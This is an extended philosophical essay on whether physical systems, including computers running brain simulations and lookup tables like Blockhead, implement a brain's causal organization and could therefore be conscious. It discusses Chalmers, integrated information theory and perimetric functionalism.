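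The other repair is to add a *causal relevance* clause. The strip of paper attached to the zero machine has no effect on what the machine does, so we might refuse to count it. But the real prime tester's calculations have no effect on its output either, since it outputs 0 whatever their result. The clause would have to count those calculations but exclude the strip of paper. We would also need a reason to exclude the copying machine, where every region affects all the others at every step.

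### Cheaper imitations

The *Journal of Cognitive Science* published Chalmers's 1993 paper almost two decades after he wrote it, followed by twelve responses over three issues. Several contributors doubted that CSAs solve the problem. Brown (2012) argues in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation* that finite CSAs without inputs have trivial implementations very similar to the ones Chalmers introduced CSAs to avoid. He also denies that a CSA is a model of computation in the usual sense, because there is no limit on how complicated its rules can be. It can therefore perform any computation in a single step, and without further restrictions it could even "compute" things that no computer can.

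A simple machine could imitate the toy network if its three regions copied one another's contents once, at the first step, and afterwards only counted. If the network starts from [1,0,0], each region will hold "100, step 1", then "100, step 2", and so on. We can work out what the network would be doing at each step and map the regions accordingly. This works from all eight starting combinations, so the machine matches far more than a single trace. An imitation of a brain with a hundred billion neurons would need a hundred billion regions with a hundred billion entries each. That is 10²² entries, which is a lot, but the machine would be nowhere near the size of the universe. If the network took inputs, each region could add them to its list.

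The machine goes wrong only if its regions hold conflicting records. Suppose that region B holds "010, step 1" while the other two hold "100, step 1". Under our mapping, all three components are then off, so without input they should stay off. But at the next step region C holds "100, step 2", which we have mapped to on. The regions all copied the same thing, so they never conflict unless someone alters one of them.

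Whether a machine of manageable size that only copies and counts can have the organization of a brain depends on whether the strong conditionals cover combinations of states that could arise only through tampering. Chalmers assumes that they do when he argues that blind imitations must become unmanageably large, and on that assumption the machine fails. But in 1993, when defining implementation for finite-state automata, he had said that we need not map every physical state if some are unreachable from certain starting points, and had called the matter unimportant. It is very important for combinatorial-state automata, because with the same allowance the machine has the organization of a brain. A defender of Chalmers should reject that allowance, but then has to explain why experience should depend on what would happen after tampering that never takes place.

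Sprevak claims that even an ordinary object will pass. He divides it into regions that touch one another. By Putnam's argument, each region implements any FSA we like. He treats whatever happens at the borders as the regions' inputs and outputs, under a mapping we are again free to choose. The regions together then go through the right sequence of lists, with each region apparently responding to the others. He says it is not hard to extend this to strong conditionals.

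That last step looks harder than Sprevak suggests. Region C must respond correctly and reliably to every combination of states in regions A and B. If it responds in the same way to two combinations that require different results, no mapping will help, as with the three clocks. If it goes into a different state for each combination, and all the regions preserve these differences afterwards, we have the machine that triples again. Neighbouring parts of a rock do affect one another, but we have no reason to think that they preserve all these differences. His construction therefore gives a rock the right trace, but it is doubtful whether it gives the rock the right organization.

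Sprevak's other complaint is more serious. Almost everything depends on the parts of a system being independent, and Chalmers's rule about separate regions is only one attempt to say what this means. Jacques Mallah has proposed different rules, and Sprevak would explain independence by what the parts *represent*. Chalmers leaves representation out of his definition because he considers it poorly understood. Including it could also make the test circular. If a physical state represents something only because someone interprets it that way, we would have to find a mind before we could apply the test for one.

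Scheutz (1999), in *When Physical Systems Realize Functions*, argues that no definition that matches physical states to computational states can overcome Putnam's argument. He proposes starting instead with the functions that physical theories describe and asking which of these a system realizes. He critically analyzed Chalmers's account in the 2012 symposium.

Recent work on artificial neural networks supports the suspicion that causal requirements are not enough. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a demanding definition, on which an algorithm must correctly predict the effects of interventions in a network. It finds that, under minimal conditions, every neural network still implements every algorithm if we may translate the network's states into new variables in any way we like. Chalmers's rule about separate regions blocks many such translations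 because it ties each component to a particular place. But the result suggests that we would still need to limit the mapping even if we added more conditionals to the definition.

Most theories of implementation try to define it by giving necessary and sufficient conditions that do not themselves mention implementation. *Computational Implementation* (2016) rejects this method and takes the relation between a physical system and a computational model as basic. That may be enough for computer scientists, who usually know what they have built. It is less useful for finding out whether a rock is conscious, because one would already need to know which computations the rock implements.

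## Does a computer running a brain simulation have the brain's organization?

Chalmers excludes rocks and clocks by requiring that each component of an automaton have its own physical part, and that these parts affect one another in the right way. These requirements might also exclude computers. A program that simulates a brain could run on a single processor, which updates the simulated neurons one at a time and stores their states wherever there is free memory. If such a machine lacks the brain's organization, we cannot use the principle of organizational invariance to argue that it is conscious.

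### Simulating and replicating

Chalmers argues that a computer simulation replicates some properties of the system it models and merely simulates the rest. A running simulation is a physical process. If it is designed correctly, its parts interact in the same pattern as the parts of the original system, so it has every property that depends on this pattern alone. Chalmers calls these properties organizational invariants. For example, a program that simulates a pocket calculator circuit by circuit really does add. But a hurricane needs wind and air, and digestion needs a particular chemistry, so a computer can only simulate them. This is his reply to the common objection that a model of a mind is no more a real mind than a model of a hurricane is a real hurricane. If experience is an organizational invariant, a simulated brain has real experiences.

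Searle argued that a program is purely syntactic, a set of rules for manipulating symbols by their shape, and that syntax alone cannot give a system thoughts about anything. Chalmers agrees that a program is syntactic, but a computer running it is a physical system whose circuits and voltages affect one another, much as neurons do. He attributes the mind to this causal process rather than to the program.

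The neuron-replacement arguments give some support to the claim that experience is an organizational invariant. But they concern a brain in which each chip replaces one neuron, and most computers aren't built that way. Chalmers therefore needs a further argument to extend the conclusion from that brain to a machine with one processor.

### From many demons to one

He does this with another series of small changes:

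1. Little demons replace the neurons one by one, and each demon does the causal work of a single neuron.
2. One demon takes over the work of two neighbouring demons, then of more and more.
3. Eventually a single demon does everything. It has a piece of paper with a mark for each neuron, and it updates the marks according to the rules the neurons followed.

The demon now resembles a processor, and the paper resembles a computer's memory. Chalmers finds it implausible that experience would change or disappear at any stage, for the same reasons as before. If the demon updated one mark a second, it would need more than 3,000 years to simulate a single step of a hundred billion neurons, but Chalmers allows a functional duplicate to run at a different speed.

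The demon is much like the man in Searle's "Chinese room". The man knows no Chinese, but he gives sensible answers to questions in Chinese by following a program's instructions for manipulating symbols. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Chalmers accepts that the man does not understand Chinese and attributes the understanding to the system as a whole. If the program simulates a brain neuron by neuron, the room contains two causal organizations, one in the man's brain and one among the marks on paper, so Chalmers would expect two minds. Even if the man memorized all the marks and did the work in his head, Chalmers thinks he would not share the simulated person's experiences, any more than he would share those of an ant that crawled into his skull.

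Replacing neurons with demons repeats the earlier argument about chips, but merging the demons is a different kind of change, because two neurons that used to work independently now depend on the same demon. Merging preserves the organization if that is only the pattern of dependence among the marks, but not if it also includes whatever does the updating. Chalmers can reply that the system goes on making the same judgements, so any loss of experience would again produce someone like Joe, who sincerely describes faint experiences as vivid. This reply will not persuade a critic who already accepts that Joe could be mistaken in this way. The series of changes also does not show that the final system meets Chalmers's own definition of implementation.

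### Two neurons on one processor

A very small simulation makes it easier to see what a computer preserves. Suppose that each of two neurons, A and B, fires at the next step exactly when the other is firing now. If only A is firing at the start, B will fire alone at the next step, then A again, and so on.

A computer with one processor and four memory cells can simulate this. Cell 1 holds A's state and cell 2 holds B's, with 1 for firing and 0 for silent. The processor can copy only one cell at a time. If it copied cell 2 straight into cell 1, it would erase A's old state before B had responded to it, so it first writes the new states to cells 3 and 4.

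| Operation | Cell 1 (A) | Cell 2 (B) | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy cell 2 into cell 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy cell 1 into cell 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy cell 3 into cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Copy cell 4 into cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After four operations, A is silent and B is firing, as the rule requires. The machine would also give the right result for the other three combinations of A and B, whatever cells 3 and 4 contained beforehand. If an engineer changed cell 1 between rounds, cell 2 would be different after the next round. The strong conditionals therefore hold from round to round, and each neuron has its own region of memory. If we count a round as one step, the machine satisfies Chalmers's definition. He is flexible about how to count steps. For a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, he thinks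 it matters little whether writing a symbol and moving along the tape count as one transition or two.

Within a round, though, the machine differs from the neurons in several ways:

- The neurons act on each other directly. The cells do nothing to each other unless the processor copies something.
- The neurons change together, while the cells change in turn. After the third operation, cells 1 and 2 both contain 0. Two silent neurons would stay silent forever, but cell 2 is about to change to 1. The mapping has to ignore this intermediate state.
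- The effect of a disturbance depends on its timing. If the engineer changes cell 1 after the second operation, it makes no difference, because the processor is about to overwrite that cell.
- A fault in the processor could disrupt both simulated neurons at once, whereas a fault in one real neuron's firing mechanism would leave the other's mechanism intact.

None of these differences counts under Chalmers's specification, which covers only how each component's next state depends on the present states, not how that dependence comes about. Someone who thinks that how it comes about matters to experience will say the machine has only part of the neurons' organization.

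### When the data move

A programmer could speed up the simulation by leaving the new states in cells 3 and 4 instead of copying them back, and using a fifth cell, a pointer, to record which pair of cells is current. A round then takes three operations: copy cell 2 into cell 3, copy cell 1 into cell 4, and change the pointer. The next round does the same in the opposite direction.

A no longer has a region of its own. When the pointer changes, cell 1 still contains 1 and cell 3 still contains 0, but A goes from firing to silent. Any region that determines A's state must therefore include the pointer. So must any region that determines B's state, so the two regions overlap. The machine carries out the same simulation as before, but it breaks Chalmers's rule.

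Chalmers noticed this problem himself. His example is virtual memory, in which a computer keeps a value wherever there is free space and uses a pointer to find it. He suspected that his rule was too strict, but he could not simply drop it. Imagine a drum with four positions, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. It turns from 10 to 01 and from 01 to 10, and it stays put at 00 and 11. If we count A as firing at 10 and 11, and B as firing at 01 and 11, the drum obeys all the rules for the two neurons, although it has only one moving part. Chalmers shows that this works in general, so without some requirement of independence, a clock with a dial would again count as having the organization of a brain without inputs.

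He suggests two ways to loosen the rule. One is a weaker condition of independence, which he does not spell out. We might require only that A and B be in different places for each setting of the pointer. This would admit the quicker machine, but it would also admit some strange systems. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, imagines a wall of frozen human brains, one for every state a brain can be in. A computer moves an arrow from each brain to the one whose state would come next. Wherever the arrow points, every neuron has its own place in that brain, so the wall meets the condition. Shiller thinks it plausible that the wall would not be conscious. We could exclude it by requiring the contents of the parts to change, since nothing in the frozen brains changes, but we would then need to explain why such change matters.

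Chalmers's other suggestion is a two-stage definition. At the first stage, the machine implements a larger automaton under the strict rule. Its components are the five cells and a counter that keeps track of the next operation, and each of them has its own region. At the second stage, a mathematical relation connects this automaton with the two-neuron one. If c₁ to c₄ are the contents of the cells and p is the pointer, then at the start of each round:

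- A = c₁ if p = 0, and A = c₃ if p = 1
- B = c₂ if p = 0, and B = c₄ if p = 1

The first stage covers all the questions about physical causes, and the second is pure mathematics. But we still have to decide which mathematical relations to allow. The drum implements an automaton with a single component, and the formula "A = 1 if the drum is at 10 or 11" connects that automaton with the two neurons. If we allow every formula, the drum passes this test too.

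Chalmers leaves open how far the conditions can be loosened before they admit the wrong systems. He claims only that his strict conditions are sufficient for implementation, which is enough to answer Putnam but does not settle whether many simulated brains have the brain's organization. A simulation that keeps every neuron at a fixed address meets the strict conditions, while the same program on a machine with virtual memory may not. It would be odd if someone's consciousness depended on how a computer manages its memory, so a defender of Chalmers has good reason to want looser conditions, though nobody has yet found satisfactory ones.

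### Modelling a cause and having it

In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2012) makes an objection that would apply even if every neuron had a fixed address. He agrees that a computer can model almost any physical system closely enough to explain how it works, but denies that the model thereby has the system's causal structure. In a simulation of the solar system, no planets move and none attracts another. The computer's causal structure is that of hardware executing an algorithm. It mirrors the planets only *formally*, in the sense that we can systematically interpret its symbols as standing for them. Similarly, the equation x² + y² = r² describes a circle but is not round.

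Harnad thinks people overlook this in the case of minds because only the person who has a mind can observe it directly. Anyone can see that a synthetic heart pumps blood and a simulated heart does not, but nobody can look at a simulated brain and see whether it feels anything. He allows that a synthetic device without neurons might feel, but he thinks feeling may depend on physical dynamics of some kind, as heating and flying do. If so, the switch in Dancing Qualia might turn feeling on or off without affecting what the subject says.

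The word "formally" understates what the computer does. In the two-neuron machine, a change to the voltage in cell 1 alters the later voltage in cell 2, whether or not anyone interprets the cells as neurons. Harnad is right that the hardware obeys different equations from a brain, but so would a brain made of silicon chips. This difference is therefore a reason to doubt that experience is an organizational invariant, but not that a computer can share a brain's organization.

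Harnad also doubts that a program could reproduce everything a brain does. A robot needs real sensors and limbs, which no algorithm can replace. He suspects that most of what happens throughout the brain is sensing and moving, which would leave no purely computational core to run on a computer connected to the sensors and limbs. He regards this as an empirical question.

### Numbers that do nothing by themselves

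Shiller is more sympathetic to functionalism, and he grants that a computer might have the right organization. His concern is that it might have it in the wrong way. He argues that the parts of a conscious system should have *integrity*, meaning that the material which determines the state of each part should be reasonably unified. He finds several respects in which brains have more of it than ordinary computers:

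- A neuron affects its neighbours by releasing chemicals. A number in memory does nothing until a processor reads it, alters it and stores the result.
- The same neurons remain in place throughout a person's life, although their molecules gradually change. A computer may store a number in one place now and in another later, and different processors may do the same job on different occasions.
- Numbers that are next to each other as far as the program is concerned may be far apart in the hardware.
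- A system with many processors may decide only at the last moment which of them will handle the next layer of a neural network. Until then, it is not settled which hardware makes up the rest of the network.

To show why this might matter, Shiller describes a "brain transducer". The machine takes in a frozen brain, dismantles it, and builds a new frozen brain out of different atoms, in the state that the old one would have entered next. It then does the same with the new brain. His intuition is that the series of frozen brains would not be conscious. A neural network on a computer works similarly, since the processor reads one set of activity levels and writes the next set somewhere else.

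The intuition may have more to do with freezing and destroying brains than with moving data. Shiller finds the case for most of his individual constraints fairly weak, and he concedes that rules about which regions count as parts might exclude human brains. He adds that testimony cannot settle the matter, just as it cannot for gradual neuron replacement.

Shiller objects to particular computer designs, not to silicon. Engineers could give each simulated neuron a permanent place in memory, or build chips that, like Intel's Loihi, store the strength of a connection where they use it. If his constraints are correct, two computers could run the same simulation and produce the same behaviour, but only the one with the right memory layout would be conscious.

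### Does a brain have a software level?

So far we have assumed that someone could write a program with the brain's fine-grained organization. Euan McLean questions this in *Is the mind a program?*, a post on LessWrong. His target is the claim that a computer small enough to fit on Earth could simulate a brain in real time and have the same experience as that brain. For this to be true, there must be a description of the brain that is

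- simple enough for the computer to handle;
- *causally closed*, so that we can predict its next state without any of the details it leaves out;
- detailed enough to determine the experience.

Computers have a level like this because engineers separate software from hardware so that the same program can run on different machines. McLean argues that brains had no need to evolve this separation, because a brain never has to run another brain's program. The separation also wastes energy, and chips that closely integrate software and hardware can be 10,000 times more efficient than ordinary processors. Evolution also tends to build new mechanisms by modifying existing ones, which spreads small changes throughout the system instead of keeping them in a separate module.

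His main example is ATP, a molecule that supplies cells with energy. Drawing on work by Rosa Cao, he lists four ways changes in ATP might affect neuron firing. For example, ATP carries signals between cells, and one of its breakdown products inhibits firing. A simulation that leaves ATP out may therefore make wrong predictions. One that includes ATP must also include whatever affects it, such as temperature and electric fields, and soon becomes too large to run.

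Several readers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that no interesting system is perfectly causally closed, giving the example of a wiring fault affecting their own laptop's behaviour. Another suggested that fluctuations in ATP might only be a source of errors, which the brain has enough redundancy to tolerate. McLean replied that causal closure comes in degrees, and that with so many mechanisms that might matter, at least one probably does. A third reader objected that an imperfect replica could still be conscious. McLean answered that he was arguing only against the claim that it would have the *same* experience.

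Chalmers discussed a related worry in 1993, that a simulation has limited precision. He answered that brains are noisy, so their proper functioning can hardly depend on the tenth decimal place of some quantity. A simulation might not do exactly what a particular brain does, but it would do something that brain might have done if the noise had been slightly different. This is a good answer where ATP varies at random, but it doesn't help where changes in ATP have regular effects on firing, because those effects are part of the organization and the simulation has to include them.

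Like the doubts about replacing a neuron with a chip, McLean's argument makes the principle of organizational invariance less likely to apply to any simulation we could run, without counting against the principle itself. In a later post, *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, McLean writes that his confidence in computational functionalism has fallen from about 80 percent to about 30 percent. He still thinks AI could be conscious, since a system might have whatever produces consciousness even if that isn't running the right program.

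### A criterion that excludes conventional computers

Integrated information theory (IIT) offers what Chalmers's principle lacks, a condition that is meant to be both necessary and sufficient. Roughly, a theorist applies it as follows:

1. Take a group of physical units, such as neurons or logic gates, in their present states. Work out how far these states constrain what the group's own past and future states could be.
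2. Find the way of cutting the group into parts that weakens this constraint the least. The amount lost is the group's integrated information, φ. If some cut makes no difference, φ is zero.
3. Compare the group with others that overlap it. A group with more integrated information than any of its rivals is a *complex*, and only complexes are conscious.
4. Describe all the constraints within the complex. This "cause-effect structure" determines what its experience is like.

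A theorist who follows these steps cannot choose whatever mapping is convenient. Shiller cites IIT as a prominent theory that specifies how to divide a system into parts, which Chalmers's definition leaves too open. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* describes the properties IIT relies on as neither computational nor distinctively biological. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial silicon brain would be conscious as we are if its causal structure were similar enough to ours.

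*What we are is more than what we do* predicts that a conventional computer, by contrast, would break down into many parts without any meaningful causal structure, regardless of its software. The two-neuron example suggests why. Each real neuron determines the other's next state, so cutting either connection makes a difference. In the computer, each operation changes only one cell, and cells 1 and 2 influence each other only through the processor, over a whole round. IIT allows for larger units and longer time steps, but only where these have more integrated information than smaller units and shorter steps, and its defenders do not expect this in a conventional computer.

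Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch defended this conclusion in *Consciousness* (2015) by pointing out that a simulation of a giant star does not bend space-time around the computer. Chalmers can answer this as he answers the hurricane objection, since mass is not an organizational invariant. But Tononi and Koch accept that the computer running a simulation is as real as a brain. Their stronger argument is that the computer's physical parts do not affect one another the way neurons do.

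Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) worked this argument out for specific machines in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*. They considered pairs of systems built from Boolean units, which are either on or off and follow logical rules. One system in each pair is a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory and simulates the other system with full functional equivalence. The researchers applied the principles of IIT to both.

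Findlay and colleagues found that two systems can be functionally equivalent without having equivalent experiences, whatever the simulated system does. They conclude that, according to IIT, a digital computer could simulate our behaviour without having our experiences, perhaps even if it simulates our neurons. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes the computer's cause-effect structure as fundamentally different from that of the system it simulates.

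The demonstration shows that IIT's conclusion about computers follows from the theory's principles and is not just a guess about large machines. It is not independent evidence for IIT, so it gives someone who rejects those principles no reason to accept the conclusion.

The result also counts more clearly against computational functionalism than against Chalmers. Findlay and colleagues define computational functionalism as the thesis that the right computations are necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Defenders of IIT often use "functional equivalence" more loosely than Chalmers uses "same organization". *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* reproduces an example with three systems, each made of three binary units. All three compute the same function and go through the same overall pattern of states, but their connections and cause-effect structures differ. Chalmers would not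 call these systems isomorphs, because if their units matched one to one and followed the same rules, they would have the same connections. The three systems resemble the network and the drum, which share a table of states but differ in organization.

Whether a stored-program computer is an isomorph of the system it simulates depends on how strictly we read Chalmers's rule about separate regions. On a strict reading it may not be, in which case Chalmers and Findlay et al. could both be right. On a looser reading it is, and IIT contradicts Chalmers's principle. On either reading, they disagree about gradually replacing the brain with chips running software. Chalmers thinks this would preserve experience, while according to IIT experience would fade.

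### Functionalist replies

Kanai and Ma respond to Findlay and colleagues by distinguishing three relations. A computer *externally simulates* a brain if an observer interprets its states as representing the brain's states. It *implements* the brain's computation if its states also follow the right transitions across the relevant inputs and disturbances. It *intrinsically realizes* the computation if, in addition, these states are real differences within the machine that affect what it does, rather than groupings an observer imposes. Kanai and Ma argue that calling a computer a simulation establishes only the first relation and leaves open whether the other two hold. They do not claim that every simulation is conscious, but they argue that anyone who denies that one is conscious must identify a relevant causal structure that it lacks.

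IIT meets this challenge because it specifies the structure that a conventional computer supposedly lacks. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that the theory concerns what a physical system can do to itself, not the abstract computation it carries out. It remains an open question whether consciousness depends on this structure, and the theory's other conclusions give some reason to doubt that it does.

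In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson discusses a simple circuit for decoding Reed–Solomon codes, which correct errors in data. IIT seems to imply that a large enough version of this circuit would be far more conscious than a human being. Tononi sent him a rebuttal. Shiller reports that the theory's chief proponents accept that certain complex structures of logic gates would be conscious, while a perfect simulation of a human brain on an ordinary processor would not. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* adds that a system that is stuck in one state and does nothing might have an experience of "pure presence". Under IIT, then, the simulated brain is not conscious, but some systems that most people would want to exclude are. φ is also 0 for any network without feedback, even one that behaves exactly like a conscious being, which has led to a separate objection called the unfolding argument.

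Defenders of IIT can reply that our intuitions about circuits are weak evidence. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* argues that the dispute will be decided by how well each theory explains human consciousness, not by how sophisticated artificial systems become. This is reasonable, but evidence from humans may not settle whether a computer could be conscious. *The Problem with Phi* reports Tononi and Koch's view that an electronic device with connections and dynamics like the brain's would be conscious, while a human-equivalent emulation on a conventional computer would not. Both machines could say the same things about their experiences. A human brain has both the features that IIT requires and those that functionalists consider sufficient. Studying humans could therefore show that one theory explains our experience better, but it would not give us a case in which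 one set of features is present without the other.

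## Is it enough to have the right inputs and outputs?

Memory layout and feedback loops matter only if consciousness depends on what happens inside a system. The boldest way to loosen the principle of organizational invariance is to say that only inputs and outputs matter, so a system has the same experiences as a conscious brain whenever its outputs depend on its inputs in the same way. A simulated brain would then qualify regardless of where in memory the computer stored its neurons, and so would a lookup table with the same inputs and outputs. A rock would not, since it doesn't respond to anything as a brain does.

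### A machine that only looks things up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a machine that looks up ready-made replies in a table and so answers questions as an intelligent person would. Philosophers usually call the machine "Blockhead", though Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had considered a similar table in 1956.

In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, the philosopher Michael Pelczar (2026) describes a version that controls a human body. A surgeon removes a woman's brain and uses radio links to connect the cut nerves to a computer, which runs a workbook of spreadsheets. Each row of a sheet lists a possible state of her sense organs, a state of her muscles and the number of another sheet. At every moment the computer finds the row that matches the incoming signals, puts her muscles into the listed state and opens the listed sheet. The workbook needs many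 sheets because with only one, she would respond to the same input in the same way every time and could never learn. If it has enough, her body behaves exactly as it would have under her brain's control, and would do so in any other circumstances too.

The table has to be enormous. If a machine receives one of k possible inputs at each of n steps and stores an output for every possible history, it needs

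k + k² + … + kⁿ

entries. With two possible inputs and three steps, that is 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. For someone typing on a keyboard with 100 keys, there are 100⁴⁰ = 10⁸⁰ possible histories after only 40 keystrokes, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Eyes and ears deliver far more than 100 possible inputs at a time. Pelczar agrees that nobody could build Blockhead and uses it only to separate theories that care about internal processing from those that do not.

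Most functionalists deny that Blockhead has a mind. Block defends "psychologism", the doctrine that two systems could have the same actual and potential behaviour while only one of them is intelligent, because they process information differently. Functionalists have reason to agree, since they define a mental state partly by its relations to other mental states. Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, point out that a person draws inferences, searches her memory and estimates values before she answers, whereas Blockhead only searches its table. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues, against Block, that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence.

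Chalmers's principle does not apply to Blockhead because Blockhead is not an isomorph of a brain. A brain has billions of parts that act on one another, while in the workbook only the number of the open sheet changes. But if automata without internal parts are enough to describe a mind, the table might have one too. Every history of inputs leads to its own place in the table, as it does in an input memory, so the table may implement every finite-state automaton with the right inputs and outputs. A finite table eventually runs out, but Chalmers notes that a human life is finite too. He finds it troubling that even an infinite table might be as conscious as a person.

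### Merging states

The same problem arises without a table. Suppose a lamp should be on whenever someone has pressed a button an odd number of times. One machine counts the presses in a cycle of four positions, from 0 to 3, and lights the lamp at 1 and 3. Another uses a cycle of six and lights the lamp at 1, 3 and 5.

In the first machine, positions 0 and 2 would lead to the same outputs whatever inputs came next, so we can treat them as a single state. The same is true of positions 1 and 3. Merging the second machine's positions also leaves two states, "even" and "odd", so both machines implement the same two-state automaton. This kind of merging is the basis of the minimization theorem, which Chalmers used to show how functionalism could collapse into behaviourism. Blockhead's workbook would shrink too, because we can merge any two sheets that could never lead to different behaviour.

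To avoid the collapse, Chalmers describes minds with combinatorial-state automata instead, but this is not quite enough. A combinatorial-state automaton can have just one component, and a brain implements both a one-component automaton, when treated as a single part, and an automaton with billions of components. If extra structure never matters when something simpler would produce the same behaviour, then the one-component version is the one that counts. Chalmers must therefore also claim that the interaction among the parts matters. The neuron-replacement arguments do not show this, because they never alter the organization.

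### Perimetric functionalism

Pelczar thinks that how a brain's internal parts interact is a mere detail. His theory, perimetric functionalism, divides a brain into input elements, such as sensory neurons, which receive signals from outside; output elements, such as motor neurons, which send signals out; and the internal wiring between them. A brain's *perimetric properties* are the states of its input and output elements at various times, together with the output elements' dispositions to enter certain states after the input elements have been in given states. According to Pelczar, two brains with the same perimetric properties have the same mind, however different their wiring.

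Pelczar draws the boundary around the brain and not the body, so that a completely paralysed woman still has beliefs. If a surgeon reconnects a man's brain to his body in the wrong way, the man's body behaves insanely, but Pelczar can say that he is as sane as before because nothing in his brain has changed.

The argument has two stages, and the first concerns only cognition, which includes beliefs, desires and intelligence. Pelczar gives two reasons to identify cognitive properties with input-output properties:

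- **Causes.** Our beliefs and desires are whatever is primarily responsible for the behaviour that we take as evidence of them. The input-output properties of our brains are primarily responsible for that behaviour.
- **Evolution.** Natural selection favoured brains mainly for their cognitive abilities. It also favoured them mainly for making bodies behave in advantageous ways, which they do through their input-output properties.

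Neither reason is conclusive. Natural selection favoured digestion because it supplies animals with energy, but a drip that puts nutrients straight into the blood is not digesting anything. Similarly, thinking could be just one way of producing intelligent behaviour. Pelczar concedes that cognition might depend on the wiring as well, but he asks his opponents for a good reason to believe this. He considers several reasons they have given for denying that Blockhead thinks.

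David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that Blockhead is too static, because its author wrote down nearly everything in advance and only the active place in the table changes. Pelczar answers that the open sheet depends on earlier sheets and inputs, so Blockhead does adapt. He imagines a demon who wrote down every possible state of Pelczar's brain before Pelczar was born, and who now moves the brain from state to state according to these notes. Pelczar thinks he would keep all his beliefs. This is a good reply to the complaint about writing things in advance, but it doesn't show that internal structure is dispensable, because the demon is still moving a brain with billions of neurons and Blockhead has nothing comparable.

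Another objection is that Blockhead cannot reason. If a woman hears a rooster crow and infers that the sun is about to rise, her conclusion depends on her other beliefs. Pelczar replies that if beliefs are input-output states, Blockhead's beliefs depend on one another in the same way. His reply is consistent, but it assumes the view of belief that his opponents reject.

Pelczar is more persuasive about efficiency. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that intelligence must avoid searches that grow exponentially, and Jens Kipper ties intelligence to the compression of data. But Pelczar points out that warm-blooded and cold-blooded animals both regulate their temperature, though warm-blooded ones use more energy to do it. Blockhead might likewise think, but very inefficiently. A defender of internal structure should therefore argue that Blockhead lacks the interaction among states that thinking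 consists in, rather than rely on the size of its table.

### A workbook in place of the visual cortex

The second stage extends the theory to experience. Pelczar doesn't identify experiences with input-output properties, but argues that the laws of nature tie the two together. He adapts Chalmers's Dancing Qualia argument, in which a switch exchanges part of a brain for a silicon copy:

1. Blocky is physically identical to you, except that a workbook does the job of his visual cortex. It exchanges the same signals with the rest of his brain as your visual cortex does with the rest of yours.
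2. Flipping a switch gives Blocky your visual cortex and gives you his workbook.
3. The flip does not affect the perimetric properties of Blocky's brain. By the first stage of the argument, his beliefs therefore stay the same, and he goes on believing that his visual experience is constant.
4. A sane and sober person could not miss a sudden, dramatic change in his own experience, so there was no such change.
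5. After the flip, Blocky's brain is physically just like yours before it, so he has the visual experience that you had. Since his experience didn't change, he already had it when he was using the workbook.
6. The same goes for other kinds of experience and for any two brains with the same perimetric properties. Blockhead would therefore have the experiences of an ordinary human being.

Pelczar regards steps 3 and 4 as the controversial ones. Step 4 faces the same objections as before, including that the flip may also alter Blocky's memory. Step 3 is plausible even to many opponents of perimetric functionalism. All the neurons outside the visual cortex do exactly what they did before, and Blocky presumably uses some of them to form judgements about what he sees.

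The argument breaks down at step 6. To turn Blocky, who still has most of a human brain, into Blockhead, who has none of it, the surgeon must eventually replace the neurons with which the patient judges and believes. If believing requires a certain internal organization, the beliefs will disappear along with that organization, and nobody will be left who is wrong about his own experience. Someone who accepts the first stage will say that the beliefs survive, but then the argument depends on the first stage. Chalmers doesn't have this problem, because his silicon copy preserves the organization that most functionalists think constitutes belief.

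The same difficulty arises if the change is gradual. Suppose the surgeon first replaces each neuron with a small lookup table that stores how that neuron would respond. The result is still a functional isomorph of the brain. She then merges two neighbouring tables into one that records only how the pair responds to signals from outside it, and continues until a single table is left. The demon who replaced the neurons kept a mark on paper for each one, but the merged tables keep no record of the individual neurons. Each merger therefore reduces the organization, though the patient's behaviour never changes. Pelczar's opponents have to say that his thoughts fade without any outward sign. That is uncomfortable, but they accepted something similar when they denied that Blockhead has a mind.

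Even if Pelczar is right, his thesis has the same limitation as Chalmers's principle, because it too is a claim of sameness. Pelczar holds that whatever sufficiently resembles a thinking brain in its inputs and outputs has similar thoughts, but this doesn't determine which things think in the first place, so we have to start from our own case. He imagines an abandoned spacecraft full of living alien brains in vats, with wiring and perimetric properties unlike any we know, and admits that we couldn't use his theory to work out what kind of thoughts they have. He also doesn't specify how close the resemblance has to be. Perimetric functionalism would greatly increase the number of systems that count as duplicates of a conscious person, but we still couldn't use it to determine whether a thermostat or a bat is conscious.

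### Unfolding a loop

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) presents another argument based on inputs and outputs, this time against theories that base consciousness on internal structure. These include integrated information theory (IIT) and Lamme's theory, which holds that visual experience occurs when signals return from later visual areas to earlier ones. On both theories, consciousness requires a *recurrent* network, in which signals can travel in a loop, rather than a *feedforward* network, in which they only move onward.

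A feedforward network can nevertheless do what a recurrent one does. Take a single unit that reports whether it has received an odd number of pulses. At each step it combines its previous state with the new input:

sₜ = 1 if sₜ₋₁ and xₜ differ, and 0 otherwise

Here xₜ is 1 if a pulse arrives at step t, and s₀ is 0. The unit needs a loop because its state at one step affects its state at the next. To unfold it for three steps, an engineer builds three units in a row. The first receives x₁, the second receives x₂ and the first unit's result, and the third receives x₃ and the second unit's result. The row produces the same outputs as the looped unit, but no signal returns to a unit it has left.

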